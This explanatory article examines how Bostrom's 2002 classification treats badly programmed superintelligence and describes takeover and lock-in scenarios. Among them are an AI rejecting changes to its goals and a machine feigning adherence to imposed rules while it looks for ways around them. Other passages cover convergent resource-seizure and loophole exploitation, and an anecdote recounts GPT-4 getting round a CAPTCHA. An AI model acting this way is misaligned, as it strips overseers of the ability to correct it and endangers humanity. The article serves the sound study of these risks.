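# Misaligned superintelligence in Bostrom's 2002 classification of existential risks

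## The 2002 paper and its four classes of existential risk

An existential risk is a threat of human extinction or of some other loss from which humanity could never recover. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted these risks into four classes, which he called bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. A bang is a sudden extinction. In the other classes, people or their descendants live on, at least for a time, and the disaster is what they lose. Bostrom lists a badly programmed superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field, as a scenario under both bangs and shrieks.

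### From a conference talk to a journal article

Bostrom first presented the material in April 2001 in Palo Alto, California, at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, an organisation concerned mainly with nanotechnology. The talk's title already included the four names. *Bangs, Whimpers, Shrieks, and Crunches* (2015), a notice from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre he later directed, gives the subtitle as "How Things Could Go Horribly Wrong" and the dates as 20–22 April. The Foresight Institute's schedule (2001) lists talks on nanotechnology by its chairman, Eric Drexler, on both days of that weekend.

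The paper's setting helps explain its emphasis on destructive uses of nanotechnology. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, a note for the institute's readers, Bostrom called the paper a "beefed-up version" of his session and mentioned that he had given these uses particular attention. They come first in his list of bangs, three places above superintelligence.

Within weeks, Bostrom had a first version. He told a mailing list on 12 May 2001 that it was a "presentable version", in a message also titled *Existential Risks* (2001). The abstract in that message covers both threats to the survival of intelligent life and threats that could permanently ruin the potential of human civilization, so the early version already included the idea that a catastrophe might leave people alive. The Journal of Evolution and Technology published Bostrom's peer-reviewed article on 1 March 2002, while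 he was at Yale.

### The grid of risks and the definition

Bostrom describes the magnitude of a risk along three dimensions. Scope is the number of people at risk, intensity is how badly each of them would fare, and probability is the best current estimate of how likely the bad outcome is. He leaves probability aside at first and combines three levels of scope with two of intensity to make a grid of six boxes, five of which he fills with familiar examples.

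| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risks |
| Local | Recession in a country | Genocide |
| Personal | Theft of your car | Death |

"Terminal" is broader than "lethal" here. A lifetime prison sentence or permanent severe brain injury is terminal for a person, and permanent enslavement is terminal for a people, because the victims, like the dead, can never again live the sort of life they aspire to. The two-part definition applies the same idea to humankind as a whole. A risk is existential if the bad outcome would either wipe out all Earth-originating intelligent life or leave it alive but "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

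In the global row of the grid, classification depends on whether humanity could recover. Bostrom classes a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade as endurable, though extremely horrible, and a worldwide dark age as endurable if it passes. A nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would be terminal for the cities it struck but not an existential disaster. By 2006, when he gave the speech that appears in *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007), he had added a "transgenerational" level of scope above the global one. This gave a separate row to permanence, which the 2002 grid includes in the meaning of "terminal".

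Bostrom uses a subjective notion of probability. Before the first atomic explosion, there was some concern that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physics has since ruled that out, but Bostrom still counts the explosion as the first man-made existential risk, because the danger had some probability given what was known at the time. He also counts all-out nuclear war as an existential risk, because we can't be sure it wouldn't exterminate humankind.

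### The four classes

All the classes except bangs depend on the notion of posthumanity. By this Bostrom means "a society of technologically highly enhanced beings", with much greater physical and intellectual capacities than ours and much longer lives, which we might one day be able to become. With that in hand, the definitions are these:

- A bang is the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life in a relatively sudden disaster, whether by accident or by a deliberate act of destruction.
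- A crunch is the permanent loss of humankind's potential to develop into posthumanity, although human life continues in some form.
- A shriek is the arrival of some form of posthumanity that is only "an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable".
- A whimper is the rise of a posthuman civilization that then evolves, gradually but irrevocably, to a point where the things we value have either disappeared completely or survive only to a minuscule degree of what was achievable.

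Two of the names come from the end of T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men", where the world ends "not with a bang but a whimper". All four are in the title of the philosopher John Earman's book on general relativity, *Bangs, Crunches, Whimpers, and Shrieks*. Bostrom said in 2006 that he meant the terminology to draw attention to the subtler kinds of existential disaster, since extinction comes to mind first.

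Posthumanity is a contentious standard for judging existential risk. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of existential risk research, Beard and Torres (2024) trace the field's first wave to an explicitly transhumanist worldview, which looks forward to people using technology to outgrow their biological limits. The crunch class shows how much the classification depends on this standard. If the transition to a posthuman world proved too difficult and human beings stayed much as they are forever, Bostrom would call that an existential disaster, under the heading "technological arrest". A reader who does not want enhancement could fairly call it an ordinary future.

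In his 2006 talk, Bostrom defined "posthumanity" more loosely, as the flourishing that civilization might attain "if everything goes well". That definition fits poorly with shrieks, which are posthuman worlds where not everything has gone well. The four classes need the 2002 definition, which is based on capacities and allows posthumanity to turn out terribly. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) replaced the posthumanity criterion as part of a revised scheme.

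Shrieks are also hard to identify because their definition contains the word "desirable". Bostrom concedes that we cannot tell which scenarios are shrieks unless we know what is desirable. He leaves that question open and relies on cases that would qualify under most reasonable views. In one of his examples, much of the value of a posthuman world depends on its including as many as possible of the people alive today. If so, even a smooth transition eighty years from now would be a shriek, barring a breakthrough in life extension or widespread use of cryonics, because almost everyone now living would have died first. The current death rate, which he puts at 150,000 people a day, could then be part of an existential disaster already under way.

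### Three questions for sorting a scenario

The definitions reduce to three questions, which a reader can put to any scenario in order:

1. Does Earth-originating intelligent life survive? If a sudden disaster ends it, the scenario is a bang.
2. If it survives, does it reach posthumanity? If human life continues but can never get there, the scenario is a crunch.
3. If posthumanity comes about, is the loss present on arrival, or does it come by gradual decay? A loss on arrival makes a shriek, and gradual decay makes a whimper.

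An asteroid impact that killed everyone would count as a bang, because intelligent life would not have survived. Bostrom estimates that the asteroid would probably have to be more than 1 km across to cause human extinction, and more likely 3–10 km. An object at least 1 km across hits the Earth about once every half a million years.

A fundamentalist religious or ecological movement could come to dominate the world, and advanced surveillance or mind control could make its government impossible to overthrow. If that government permanently restricted technology, the result would be a crunch, because intelligent life would survive but never become posthuman. Bostrom compares this scenario to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*.

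If a similar government ruled a more advanced world, the scenario would fall into a different class. An intolerant global regime, acting on mistaken religious or ethical convictions, might take charge of a posthuman world and permit only a very small part of the good things it could contain. This scenario is a shriek because posthumanity has arrived, but in a drastically narrowed form.

Bostrom describes a whimper without AI that would happen much further in the future. A civilization that has spread across galaxies meets hostile aliens with better technology, and they begin to conquer it. He classes this as a whimper rather than a bang because the civilization's territory would be so large that the conquest would take a long time.

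The world government appears under two headings because the classes sort risks by outcome, whatever the cause. All-out nuclear war is listed as a bang, but it would be a crunch if some people survived and never rebuilt a technological civilization, perhaps because earlier generations had used up the most easily extracted coal, oil and minerals. A badly programmed superintelligence can therefore appear twice without inconsistency. In one case it turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing people in the process, and in the other it takes over and enforces faulty goals.

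The fit is not perfect. The alien conquest may leave nobody alive, so the survival question has to cover how suddenly the end comes, or every fatal whimper would count as a bang. A slow extinction before posthumanity does not clearly fit any class, because it is too gradual for a bang and a crunch requires human life to continue. (Bostrom does mention a gradual loss of human fertility, but only among the hazards he left off the list of bangs as too unlikely.) The definitions also differ in wording, since bangs concern Earth-originating intelligent life and crunches concern human life. This makes no difference for an asteroid, but an intelligent machine that outlived its makers would be Earth-originating intelligent life without being human life.

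### Probabilities and the Maxipok rule

Within each class, Bostrom lists the scenarios roughly from most to least probable, though he offers the order more as a basis for discussion than as a firm claim. The first of the eleven bangs is deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, followed by nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living, and badly programmed superintelligence. Asteroids and runaway global warming come last. Among the shrieks, the takeover of the world by an upload (a human mind transferred to a computer) comes before flawed superintelligence.

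In his 2006 talk, Bostrom listed superintelligence second among the bangs and first among the shrieks, though he said his criterion for listing items was to some extent arbitrary. He did not add up the entries for AI in either 2002 or 2006, so a rank within one class does not show how likely he thought an AI disaster of any kind was.

Bostrom compares the classes only in passing. He considers a crunch much less likely than a bang, and advises against giving crunches a dominant role in anyone's thinking unless technological and economic development slows substantially. He writes that shrieks "appear to have substantial probability" and that strategic planning should take them seriously. He also sees significant probability in two whimpers, the erosion of human values by evolution and conquest by aliens, but thinks the second can be left to future generations.

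Bostrom's "subjective opinion" was that setting the total probability of an existential disaster below 25% "would be misguided", and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. The figure has no time limit. It covers all four classes together, so it is a mistake to quote it as a 25% chance of human extinction.

Bostrom's 25% figure is a judgement on the balance of evidence. He describes a direct method of estimating the risk, which is to assign a probability to each way of failing and subtract the sum from one to get the chance of success, and an indirect method, which uses general considerations such as the absence of any sign of alien civilizations. He does not fill in the numbers. In 2006 he said that this figure and others, including the astronomer Martin Rees's 50% for the next hundred years, were "grabbed from a hat, to some extent". He also noted that people who believe the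 risk is high are more likely to write books about it. He thought that even a 1% risk would deserve serious study with so much at stake.

Because the stakes are so large, Bostrom proposes a rule of thumb he calls Maxipok: "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome", where an okay outcome is any future without an existential disaster. He contrasts it with maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. No action eliminates existential risk, so the worst case always includes extinction. Under maximin, we should therefore all start partying, as Bostrom puts it, because the best action would be the one with the greatest benefit if extinction were near.

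Bostrom offers Maxipok as a prima facie guide, since there are moral objectives besides preventing global disaster. One limitation is that the rule classes every outcome as either okay or not okay, and bangs and shrieks are both not okay. Under a literal reading of Maxipok, a policy that turned a probable extinction into an equally probable shriek would therefore be no improvement, even if billions of people who would have died in the bang lived out their lives in the shriek.

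### Where advanced AI appears in the paper

Bostrom takes up advanced AI in eight main places, two of them footnotes.

| Place in the paper | Entry | Class or context |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Section 4.4 | Badly programmed superintelligence | Bang |
| Footnote 11 | Superintelligence that holds humanity back indefinitely | Note to the crunches |
| Section 6.1 | Take-over by a transcending upload | Shriek |
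| Section 6.2 | Flawed superintelligence | Shriek |
| Section 6.3 | Global regime of the people who control the first superintelligence | Shriek |
| Footnote 12 | Conventional war between humans and human-level robots | Note to the shrieks |
| Section 9.4 | Early development of superintelligence | Policy advice |
| Appendix | Evolutionary competition among uploads and machine intelligences | Whimper |

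## A machine that turns the solar system into a calculator

In section 4.4 of his 2002 paper, Bostrom describes the extinction case in three sentences and a reference. In this scenario, the makers of the first superintelligence mistakenly give it goals that lead it to annihilate humankind. In his example, they tell it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into "a giant calculating device", killing the person who asked the question. He mentions no other deaths, but using all that matter would destroy the Earth and kill everyone else too.

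### From a maths problem to extinction

The mistake in the example is turning a subgoal into a supergoal. A system pursues a supergoal for its own sake and a subgoal only as a means to a supergoal. For someone who plans to visit a friend, buying a train ticket is a subgoal. If the friend cancels, the traveller no longer has a reason to buy the ticket, but would buy it anyway if getting the ticket were the supergoal.

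Spelled out, the example has four steps:

1. People want the answer to a mathematical problem for some further reason, such as its use in engineering or the pleasure of knowing it.
2. They build a superintelligence that has the solution as its supergoal, and they leave out the reason.
3. The machine works out that more computing power would make a correct solution more likely. Computers consist of matter, so gathering matter becomes a subgoal.
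4. None of the machine's goals gives it a reason to spare anything, so it uses the whole solar system, including the people.

The machine doesn't need to be hostile for this to happen, since people die as a side effect. The scenario counts as an accident because the makers never intended it, and the definition of a bang allows accidents. The definition also requires the disaster to be relatively sudden. Bostrom doesn't give a timescale, and dismantling planets might be slow, but people would die early on if the machine started with the Earth.

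In Bostrom's scenario, the machine annihilates humankind "assuming its enormous intellectual advantage gives it the power to do so". He doesn't argue for this assumption in section 4.4. He comes closest later in the paper, where he discusses an uploaded mind that has made itself far cleverer than everyone else. He writes that such superiority "may well" bring great power, for example through the rapid invention of new technologies.

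The disaster requires both a faulty goal and the power to act on it, so its probability is the probability of the faulty goal multiplied by the probability that a machine with that goal could carry it out. A machine whose goal was to use the whole solar system for its calculations, but which could only print text on a screen, would not be an existential threat. Someone can accept that a machine might have this goal and still doubt that intelligence alone could get it the factories, energy and raw materials it would need.

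### The Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe

For further analysis, Bostrom cites version 0.9 of a work on "Friendly AI" by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Friendly AI means AI that benefits people and doesn't harm them, even once it is far more intelligent than they are. Version 1.0 came out on 15 June 2001, after several 0.9 drafts had circulated. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) calls the example the Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe, after a conjecture in number theory. Someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, and it turns the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged for computing, exterminating humanity in the process.

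He treats this as a case of "subgoal stomp", in which a system pursues a subgoal in a way that damages its supergoal. His everyday example is putting your shoes on before your socks. He sees two obvious ways this can happen.

One possible cause is a lack of foresight. An AI with the right supergoals takes on the proof as a favour, but doesn't look far enough ahead to notice that converting the solar system would defeat its other purposes, probably including the favour. Yudkowsky thought good design could deal with this. For example, the AI could use a crude check, such as how many grams of matter an action would affect, to decide when to think harder about the consequences. He also argued that an AI intelligent enough to convert the solar system would notice that doing so was unfriendly, and that if such mistakes were a serious problem, many harmless ones would appear in the laboratory first.

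The other way is for the makers to install the proof as a supergoal, perhaps the only one. The machine would then pursue as an end in itself something its makers want only for the sake of other things. Such a goal leaves out the context of the request, which is that somebody has to be there to receive the answer and nobody wants it badly enough to kill six billion people for it. Yudkowsky wrote that such a design would take "sheer gibbering stupidity". He added that subtler versions of the same idea were common among people who worried about controlling AI, because they hoped that a fixed, unconditional goal would leave fewer loopholes.

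In Yudkowsky's analysis, the promoted subgoal is the maths problem, and gathering matter remains a means of solving it throughout. Bostrom's version is ambiguous on this point, and a reader could easily suppose that the promoted subgoal is gathering matter, so that the machine comes to want computers for their own sake.

The attribution of the idea to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, depends on a single recollection. Yudkowsky writes in his glossary that "as I recall" he first heard this version from Minsky, in slightly different words. LessWrong's wiki entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says the idea "possibly originates" with Minsky, but its editor created it so that an updated edition of Yudkowsky's text could link to it, which makes it poor independent evidence. Minsky may well have told the story, but that wouldn't show that he invented it. The general theme is much older.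 *Superintelligence 12*, notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, traces it to genies and King Midas, and dates its first use for AI to 1947 at the latest, in the story "With Folded Hands".

### Whether the subgoal error is necessary

A machine could consume the solar system even if nobody had promoted a subgoal to a supergoal. Yudkowsky gives the more general reason a few pages later, when he describes "convergent subgoals", which are useful for many different supergoals. More computing and physical power help with almost anything. If they would help fulfil a supergoal even slightly better, turning the solar system into computers or machinery is a useful step, unless some other part of the machine's goals places value on how things are now.

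The machine might use the whole solar system for a tiny gain. Suppose it values a correct proof at 1 and anything else at 0. It has already found a proof and is 99.9999% sure that it is correct, so the expected value is 0.999999. Using the whole solar system to check the proof again would raise this to 0.9999999, a gain of 0.0000009. If nothing else matters to the machine, it would go ahead. If it valued humanity's survival at one millionth on the same scale, the loss would outweigh the gain and it would leave us alone.

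The calculation depends on the goal having an upper limit. With a goal such as making as many paperclips as possible, every extra planet brings a large gain, so giving human survival a tiny weight wouldn't stop the machine. The calculation also assumes that the machine can never be completely certain it has succeeded. Yudkowsky considered goals that no later event can undo, and thought that a machine that had fulfilled one would have no further reason to exist. It might then fall idle or act at random. A proof looks like a goal of this kind, which would confine the danger to the time before the machine found it. *Superintelligence 12* gives the opposite answer, taken from Bostrom's 2014 book, that a machine that wanted exactly ten paperclips would always do better to increase its certainty that there were ten than to stop.

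The machine's basic design fault is that its goal leaves out nearly everything people care about, and it pursues that goal without limit. Promoting a subgoal to the main goal is one way to make this mistake. The first sentence of Bostrom's entry also covers other ways, since it mentions only goals that lead the machine to annihilate humankind, without specifying how it came to have them.

Some critics dispute the assumption that the machine would pursue its goal without limit. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 12*, one reader cites the economist Herbert Simon's observation that people settle for a solution that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. On this view, a sensibly designed machine would do the same. Another reader proposes telling the machine to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing people or otherwise disturbing the world. The reader argues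 that if the machine can't understand the second half of that instruction, there is no reason to expect it to understand the first.

This is a fair reply to the bare example, but one half is harder than the other. Everything a machine does disturbs the world somehow, if only by using electricity. To obey, the machine would have to know which disturbances people mind, and that takes far more knowledge of human values than counting paperclips does.

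The computer scientist Ben Goertzel, who works on building general AI, doubts the premise about convergence. In his 2014 book, Bostrom argues that a "broad spectrum" of intelligent agents would pursue goals such as acquiring resources. In his review *Superintelligence*, published in the same journal as Bostrom's 2002 article, Goertzel (2015) objects that this could mean 90 per cent of them or 0.01 per cent, and that nobody knows enough to choose between the figures. The logic of the Riemann example survives this objection, but it can't be used to estimate how likely the outcome is.

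### Fourth of eleven, and the war with the robots

In Bostrom's rough ranking of the eleven bangs, badly programmed superintelligence comes fourth, just above a genetically engineered virus and an accident with nanotechnology. He gives no reason for its position, but he briefly explains why he puts the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first: a self-replicating robot that destroys the biosphere seems considerably easier to build than a defence against it.

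The ranking is also less informative than it looks, because the entries overlap. A superintelligence might well use nanotechnology to take the planets apart, and Bostrom lists which of the two technologies will come first among the questions a proper estimate would have to settle. It is also unclear whether the surviving machine would count as Earth-originating intelligent life. If it did, the scenario might not be a bang.

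In footnote 12, attached to his discussion of shrieks, Bostrom gives an "extremely small" probability to robots of roughly human ability exterminating us in a conventional war. He describes the idea as common in the mass media and cites Kevin Warwick's book *March of the Machines* as a defence of it.

A war with robots of human-level intelligence would have little in common with the calculator example except extinction. Such robots would lack the enormous intellectual advantage that the scenario in section 4.4 requires, so they would have to defeat us by ordinary military means, and we could fight back. The superintelligence in the calculator example kills people without a war, because they are in the way of its task.

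Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom suggests that the less plausible story is better known because of "good-story bias". We get much of our sense of the future from fiction, so we overestimate how likely the disasters that make good plots are. A film in which heroes repel an army of robots is more fun to watch than one in which everybody suddenly dies. He therefore thinks we should shift some of our belief from dramatic scenarios to dull ones. Yudkowsky similarly suspected that tales of enslaved or rebellious AIs come from human social instincts.

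Good-story bias also gives us some reason to discount the calculator scenario, because a wish that comes true too literally is one of the oldest plots. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) is similarly sceptical about current systems, arguing that tales of AI commandeering resources reveal more about people than about language models. The essay opens with a story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on television in 2024, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 couldn't solve one of the visual puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, so it went to a site where people hire others for odd jobs. Even at face value, the story is weak evidence about extinction. It may show a system getting round an obstacle set by its testers, but it has no bearing on whether any system could gain the power needed to meet Bostrom's condition.

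### Whether the machine would know what we meant

An obvious objection is that a machine clever enough to rebuild the solar system would surely understand that nobody wanted it to. Richard Loosemore, a researcher in mathematical and physical sciences at Wells College, makes this case in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). He discusses cases similar to the Riemann example, such as a machine whose goal is to maximize human pleasure and which puts us all on an intravenous drip. He finds them glaringly inconsistent, because the machine is supposed to be intelligent enough to be unstoppable, yet it believes that benevolence might involve doing something to people violently against their will. He argues that we would question the sanity of a person who proposed this.

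Loosemore traces the inconsistency to what he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He argues that the people who invent these scenarios assume the machine can't question its own reasoning once it has reached a conclusion. But any intelligent system would know that its knowledge is open to revision, that its probabilities contain errors, and that it sometimes has to cut a search short. The scenario works only if the machine replies "I don't care" when the programmers tell it that the drip is the result of a design error. Loosemore thinks a real system would be more likely to detect the contradiction in its design and modify itself to be safe.

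*Superintelligence 12* summarizes the answer Bostrom gives to this objection in his 2014 book. The machine knows what we meant, but its goal is, for example, to make us smile, not to do what we had in mind when we programmed that goal. Similarly, we know that sexual desire evolved because it led our ancestors to have children, but we still use contraception.

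## A superintelligence that takes over and enforces faulty goals

Section 6.2 of the 2002 paper, "Flawed superintelligence", is one sentence long. Bostrom imagines a badly programmed superintelligence that seizes power and pursues "the faulty goals it has erroneously been given". He gives no example, reference or description of life afterwards. He lists the scenario among the shrieks, so some form of posthumanity must result, but only a very narrow one.

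### One cause with two outcomes

This entry has the same cause as the extinction case, where a machine turns the solar system into a calculator, and differs only in what is left afterwards. Bostrom's sentence would describe that machine fairly well too, since it also pursues a faulty goal and harms everyone in doing so.

The classes are more useful for judging how bad an outcome would be than for preventing it. A laboratory that found a reliable way to specify goals would make both the bang and the shriek less likely, so it wouldn't need to know which one it was preventing.

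Bostrom doesn't explain why the same mistake would end intelligent life in one case and not in the other. One plausible explanation is that some faulty goals are further than others from what people value. A machine whose only goal is a mathematical proof has no reason to keep people alive. Suppose instead that its makers try to describe a good life but specify only that it should be long, healthy and contented. The machine gives everyone a much better body and mind, then keeps them all at the single pastime that makes them most contented. These people are posthuman, but their world contains very little of the good it could have.

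Goals that are nearly right aren't necessarily better than goals that are far off. A machine whose goals are about people could keep them alive in misery indefinitely if those goals were wrong in certain ways, which a machine with no interest in people would have no reason to do.

### How later readers filled the gap

The sentence leaves open whether any humans survive. In a footnote elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom allows that a superintelligence might count as a form of posthumanity. If so, a takeover by one could meet the definition of a shriek even if no humans survived.

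Later summaries tend to supply the missing details without marking them as additions. Moore (2016), in *Bangs, whimpers, crunches and shrieks*, an introduction for general readers, describes humanity as "immiserated by the perpetual rule of a supercomputer" whose goals don't further human happiness. The survivors, the misery and the endless rule are all reasonable guesses, but none of them is in Bostrom's sentence. Moore also compares the scenario to Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a computer has killed everyone except five people, whom it tortures out of hatred. The comparison is a poor one because Bostrom describes a programming error, which doesn't require the machine to have any feelings about us.

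*Existential risk*, an Alignment Forum wiki entry by Bloom, Pace and colleagues, gives a milder example, in which a flawed friendly AI misinterprets our values. Its makers meant well and partly succeeded. People under its rule might be quite happy, and perhaps only someone who knew what else had been possible would see the loss.

Both versions fit the definition of a shriek, because a world can be narrow whether or not its people are miserable. Moore describes shrieks in general as results that are undesirable for the vast majority of people, which leaves out narrow worlds whose people are content.

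### The upload and the owners

Bostrom says more about the scenarios on either side of section 6.2, and they show what he probably had in mind.

In the scenario in section 6.1, uploading comes before human-level AI. A successful upload keeps the original person's memories, skills, values and consciousness, but it is much easier to improve than a brain because its operators can run it faster, give it more computing power or streamline its design. Past a certain point, the upload becomes clever enough to improve itself, and each new version is better at designing the next. If this happens suddenly, one upload could reach superhuman intelligence while everyone else stays at roughly the human level. It could then use new inventions to stop anyone else from uploading.

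The resulting world might reflect the preferences of one egoistical person. In the worst case, Bostrom writes, those preferences would be "worse than worthless".

This remark matters for the whole class. If we count the value of a world without intelligent life as zero, a worthless world is about as bad as extinction, and a world worse than worthless has negative value, perhaps because it contains so much suffering. The definition of a shriek sets an upper limit on how good the world can be but no lower limit, so it covers both a pleasant but impoverished civilization and a world of permanent torture. Bostrom makes the remark only about the upload, but a machine with faulty goals could produce the same result.

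Section 6.3 is mainly about an intolerant world government, but its second paragraph describes a scenario in which a small group controls the first superintelligence and chooses its goals. If the machine arises suddenly and becomes powerful enough to take over, the posthuman world may reflect only the "idiosyncratic values" of the machine's owners or designers. Bostrom says that whether this is a shriek depends on what those values are, so a group that happened to choose well could avoid one. He doesn't attach this condition to section 6.2.

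| | Upload (6.1) | Flawed superintelligence (6.2) | Owners of a superintelligence (6.3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whose values win | One uploaded person's | Nobody's, since the goals are a mistake | The owners' or designers' |
| Route to power | Rapid self-improvement while others stand still | Not described | Control of a machine that arises suddenly |
| What people lose | The chance to upload, and most of what the world could have offered | Not described | Whatever good things the group doesn't value |
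| Would accurate programming prevent it? | No, because a faithful upload keeps its values | Yes, if the makers intended something good | No, because the machine obeys |

The last row shows how the problems in the three scenarios differ. In section 6.3, the machine does exactly what its makers intended, but the result may still be a disaster for everyone else. Better engineering might make this scenario more likely, because a group that doubted it could control its machine would have more reason to hold back.

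The owners could also enforce faulty goals with good intentions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes the danger that the objectives of advanced AI will perpetuate defects in today's values and curtail moral progress. If the rulers of 1700 had been able to fix their values permanently, those values would have included the acceptance of slavery. A well-meaning group today could similarly entrench a wrong that nobody yet recognises.

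More recent writers have described slower routes to a similar result. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) examines an unlikely but extreme case in which human-level AI concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions. He thinks fears of malicious superintelligence have overshadowed such risks. His scenario requires no sudden takeover and no machine far more intelligent than humans, though a concentrated economy is still far from a permanent world government.

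### How a ruler's values could become permanent

A bad ruler is an existential disaster only if the damage is permanent, as Bostrom's example of a ten-year Reich illustrates. He doesn't argue in section 6.2 that the machine's rule would last. In section 6.3 he supposes that the regime is stable, and he mentions advanced surveillance and mind control when discussing a comparable government, which he classes as a crunch. Later writers have tried to work out what would make such rule permanent, which they call "lock-in".

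One definition, reported in *what is lock in*, comes from the physicist Jess Riedel. Values are locked in if an artificial general intelligence (AGI) forms a singleton, a world order with one decision-maker at the highest level, and the singleton's values don't change over time. An AGI is a system that can do roughly any intellectual work people can. The definition requires both a singleton and stable values because a ruler can lose control of the future by losing power or by changing what it values.

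Riedel wrote *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls it the best extended discussion of the subject. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AGI would make it possible to preserve detailed specifications of values far into the future without losing information. With enough investment, people could then build institutions that faithfully pursued those values until something outside stopped them. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could last for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

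The argument starts from an agreement among great powers and a careful design. The scenario in section 6.2 involves neither, so the argument doesn't show that a flawed machine could take over. It is still relevant to what might happen after a takeover, because a superintelligence already in charge could do the careful design work itself.

Many regimes have ended because they were conquered or fell behind their neighbours, but a world government would have no neighbours. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes the possibility that such a government's constitution, enforced by AI, could last extremely long. A single country or company could also end up without rivals by seizing unclaimed resources in space. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates in *How to Make the Future Better* that the solar system offers about a billion times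 as much energy as the sunlight that falls on the Earth. Whoever seized those resources first could outgrow everyone else without fighting a war.

A machine has to judge any change to its goals by the goals it has now. Suppose its goal is to maximize contentment and somebody proposes adding freedom as a second goal. A future version that also valued freedom would produce less contentment, so the machine rejects the change. The same reasoning applies to a goal that its makers consider a mistake. Loosemore would disagree, since he expects an intelligent system to recognise and correct a design error, but such a system must already have the goal of doing what its designers meant.

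Human rulers die, and their successors reinterpret what they inherit. Software can outlast any particular computer, and a regime can compare copies of it to correct errors. Suppose a regime keeps three copies of its goals, and each copy has a one-in-a-million chance per year of becoming corrupted at a given point. If the regime compares the copies once a year and corrects any that disagrees with the other two, an error survives only if at least two copies fail at the same point in the same year. With *p* as the chance for one copy, the probability of this is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, or about three in a trillion per year. Over a billion years, the chance of a lasting error at that point is roughly 0.3%. With five copies, it falls to about one in a hundred million.

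The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. A saboteur with access to all of them, or a bug in the program that compares them, would invalidate it. It also covers only the stored text, and people have fought wars over the meaning of texts whose wording had not changed. To prevent reinterpretation, the regime would also have to preserve the systems that apply its goals, and restore an old version whenever one began to behave differently.

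**Defence against revolt.** A dictator depends on soldiers, police and officials, any of whom may refuse an order. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that it's hard for a regime to ensure its supporters never waver, and that AI with permanent values would remove this difficulty. People might also use AI to make commitments they couldn't later revoke, such as a promise to retaliate against an attack even at great cost to themselves. Rebels then couldn't hope that the government was bluffing.

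The philosopher William MacAskill adds mechanisms in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, including the first immortal beings and the ability to modify oneself in lasting ways. In the full paper, *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he introduces "lock-in escape velocity". To last indefinitely, a regime only needs a method that works until it has developed a better one, just as a patient could live indefinitely if medicine kept adding years faster than they passed.

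MacAskill thinks it fairly likely that people will develop such mechanisms within our lifetimes, though he isn't very confident. In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, he gives a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration of AI progress, will start within ten years. These are one philosopher's judgements. Many of the mechanisms would also preserve good values as easily as bad ones.

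### Reasons to doubt that it would last

The most serious doubt is whether an AI system's successors would behave as it does. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could guarantee that its AI systems won't help it trample on other countries. Even if one system is unwilling to help, it might assist in developing another that is willing. Reliably steering one system is already difficult, and doing so over many generations would presumably be harder.

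A superintelligence that wanted to improve itself would have to predict how something cleverer than itself would behave, which its own makers failed to do. It could avoid the risk by never building a successor, but then it might fall behind a rival that did. A superintelligence with no rivals would not be under that pressure. Whether it keeps its goals therefore depends a good deal on whether it has competitors, and a machine that had to redesign itself many times while competing for power might no longer have the goals it started with.

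*Demonstrating Restraint* also warns that people could use a well-intentioned solution to this problem to lock in malicious principles, and that making a system's goals impossible to change would remove one of the main ways of correcting a dangerous machine.

A thinking machine also might not stay loyal to goals that others had imposed on it. According to *Against Coercion* (2026), an agent that responds to reasons would treat imposed rules as external constraints, pretending to hold them as core principles while looking for ways around them. The owners in section 6.3 might therefore lose control of a machine they expected to obey them, but that machine wouldn't necessarily adopt the values of the rest of humanity. The paper's hopeful picture of AI systems and people respecting each other's autonomy assumes that convergent evolution would lead AI to share values such as creativity and freedom.

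*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) questions whether a system could stay fixed on a single goal. The harder its developers push it to maximize one measure, the more likely it is to exploit loopholes that raise the measure without producing the intended result. To eliminate every obstacle to its goal, the system would also have to anticipate everything that might become one, and even a computer made of every particle in the universe couldn't search through all the possibilities.

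The second point is a good reason to reject claims of perfect control, but a regime only needs to notice most threats early enough and be strong enough to survive the ones it misses. A ruler that exploits loopholes in its own measure of success still has faulty goals.

Distance might also break up an empire. In the LessWrong discussion of *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, one reader of MacAskill's summary grants that a single culture could dominate one star system, but argues that across many systems, messages limited by the speed of light would be too slow to stop settlements from drifting apart. This argument is persuasive for human settlers but weaker for machines that carry identical, error-checked copies of the same goals and so need no instructions from home. MacAskill also argues that if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, their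 first owners could in principle hold them indefinitely. In that case, even a divided galaxy would reflect the choices of whoever allocated it.

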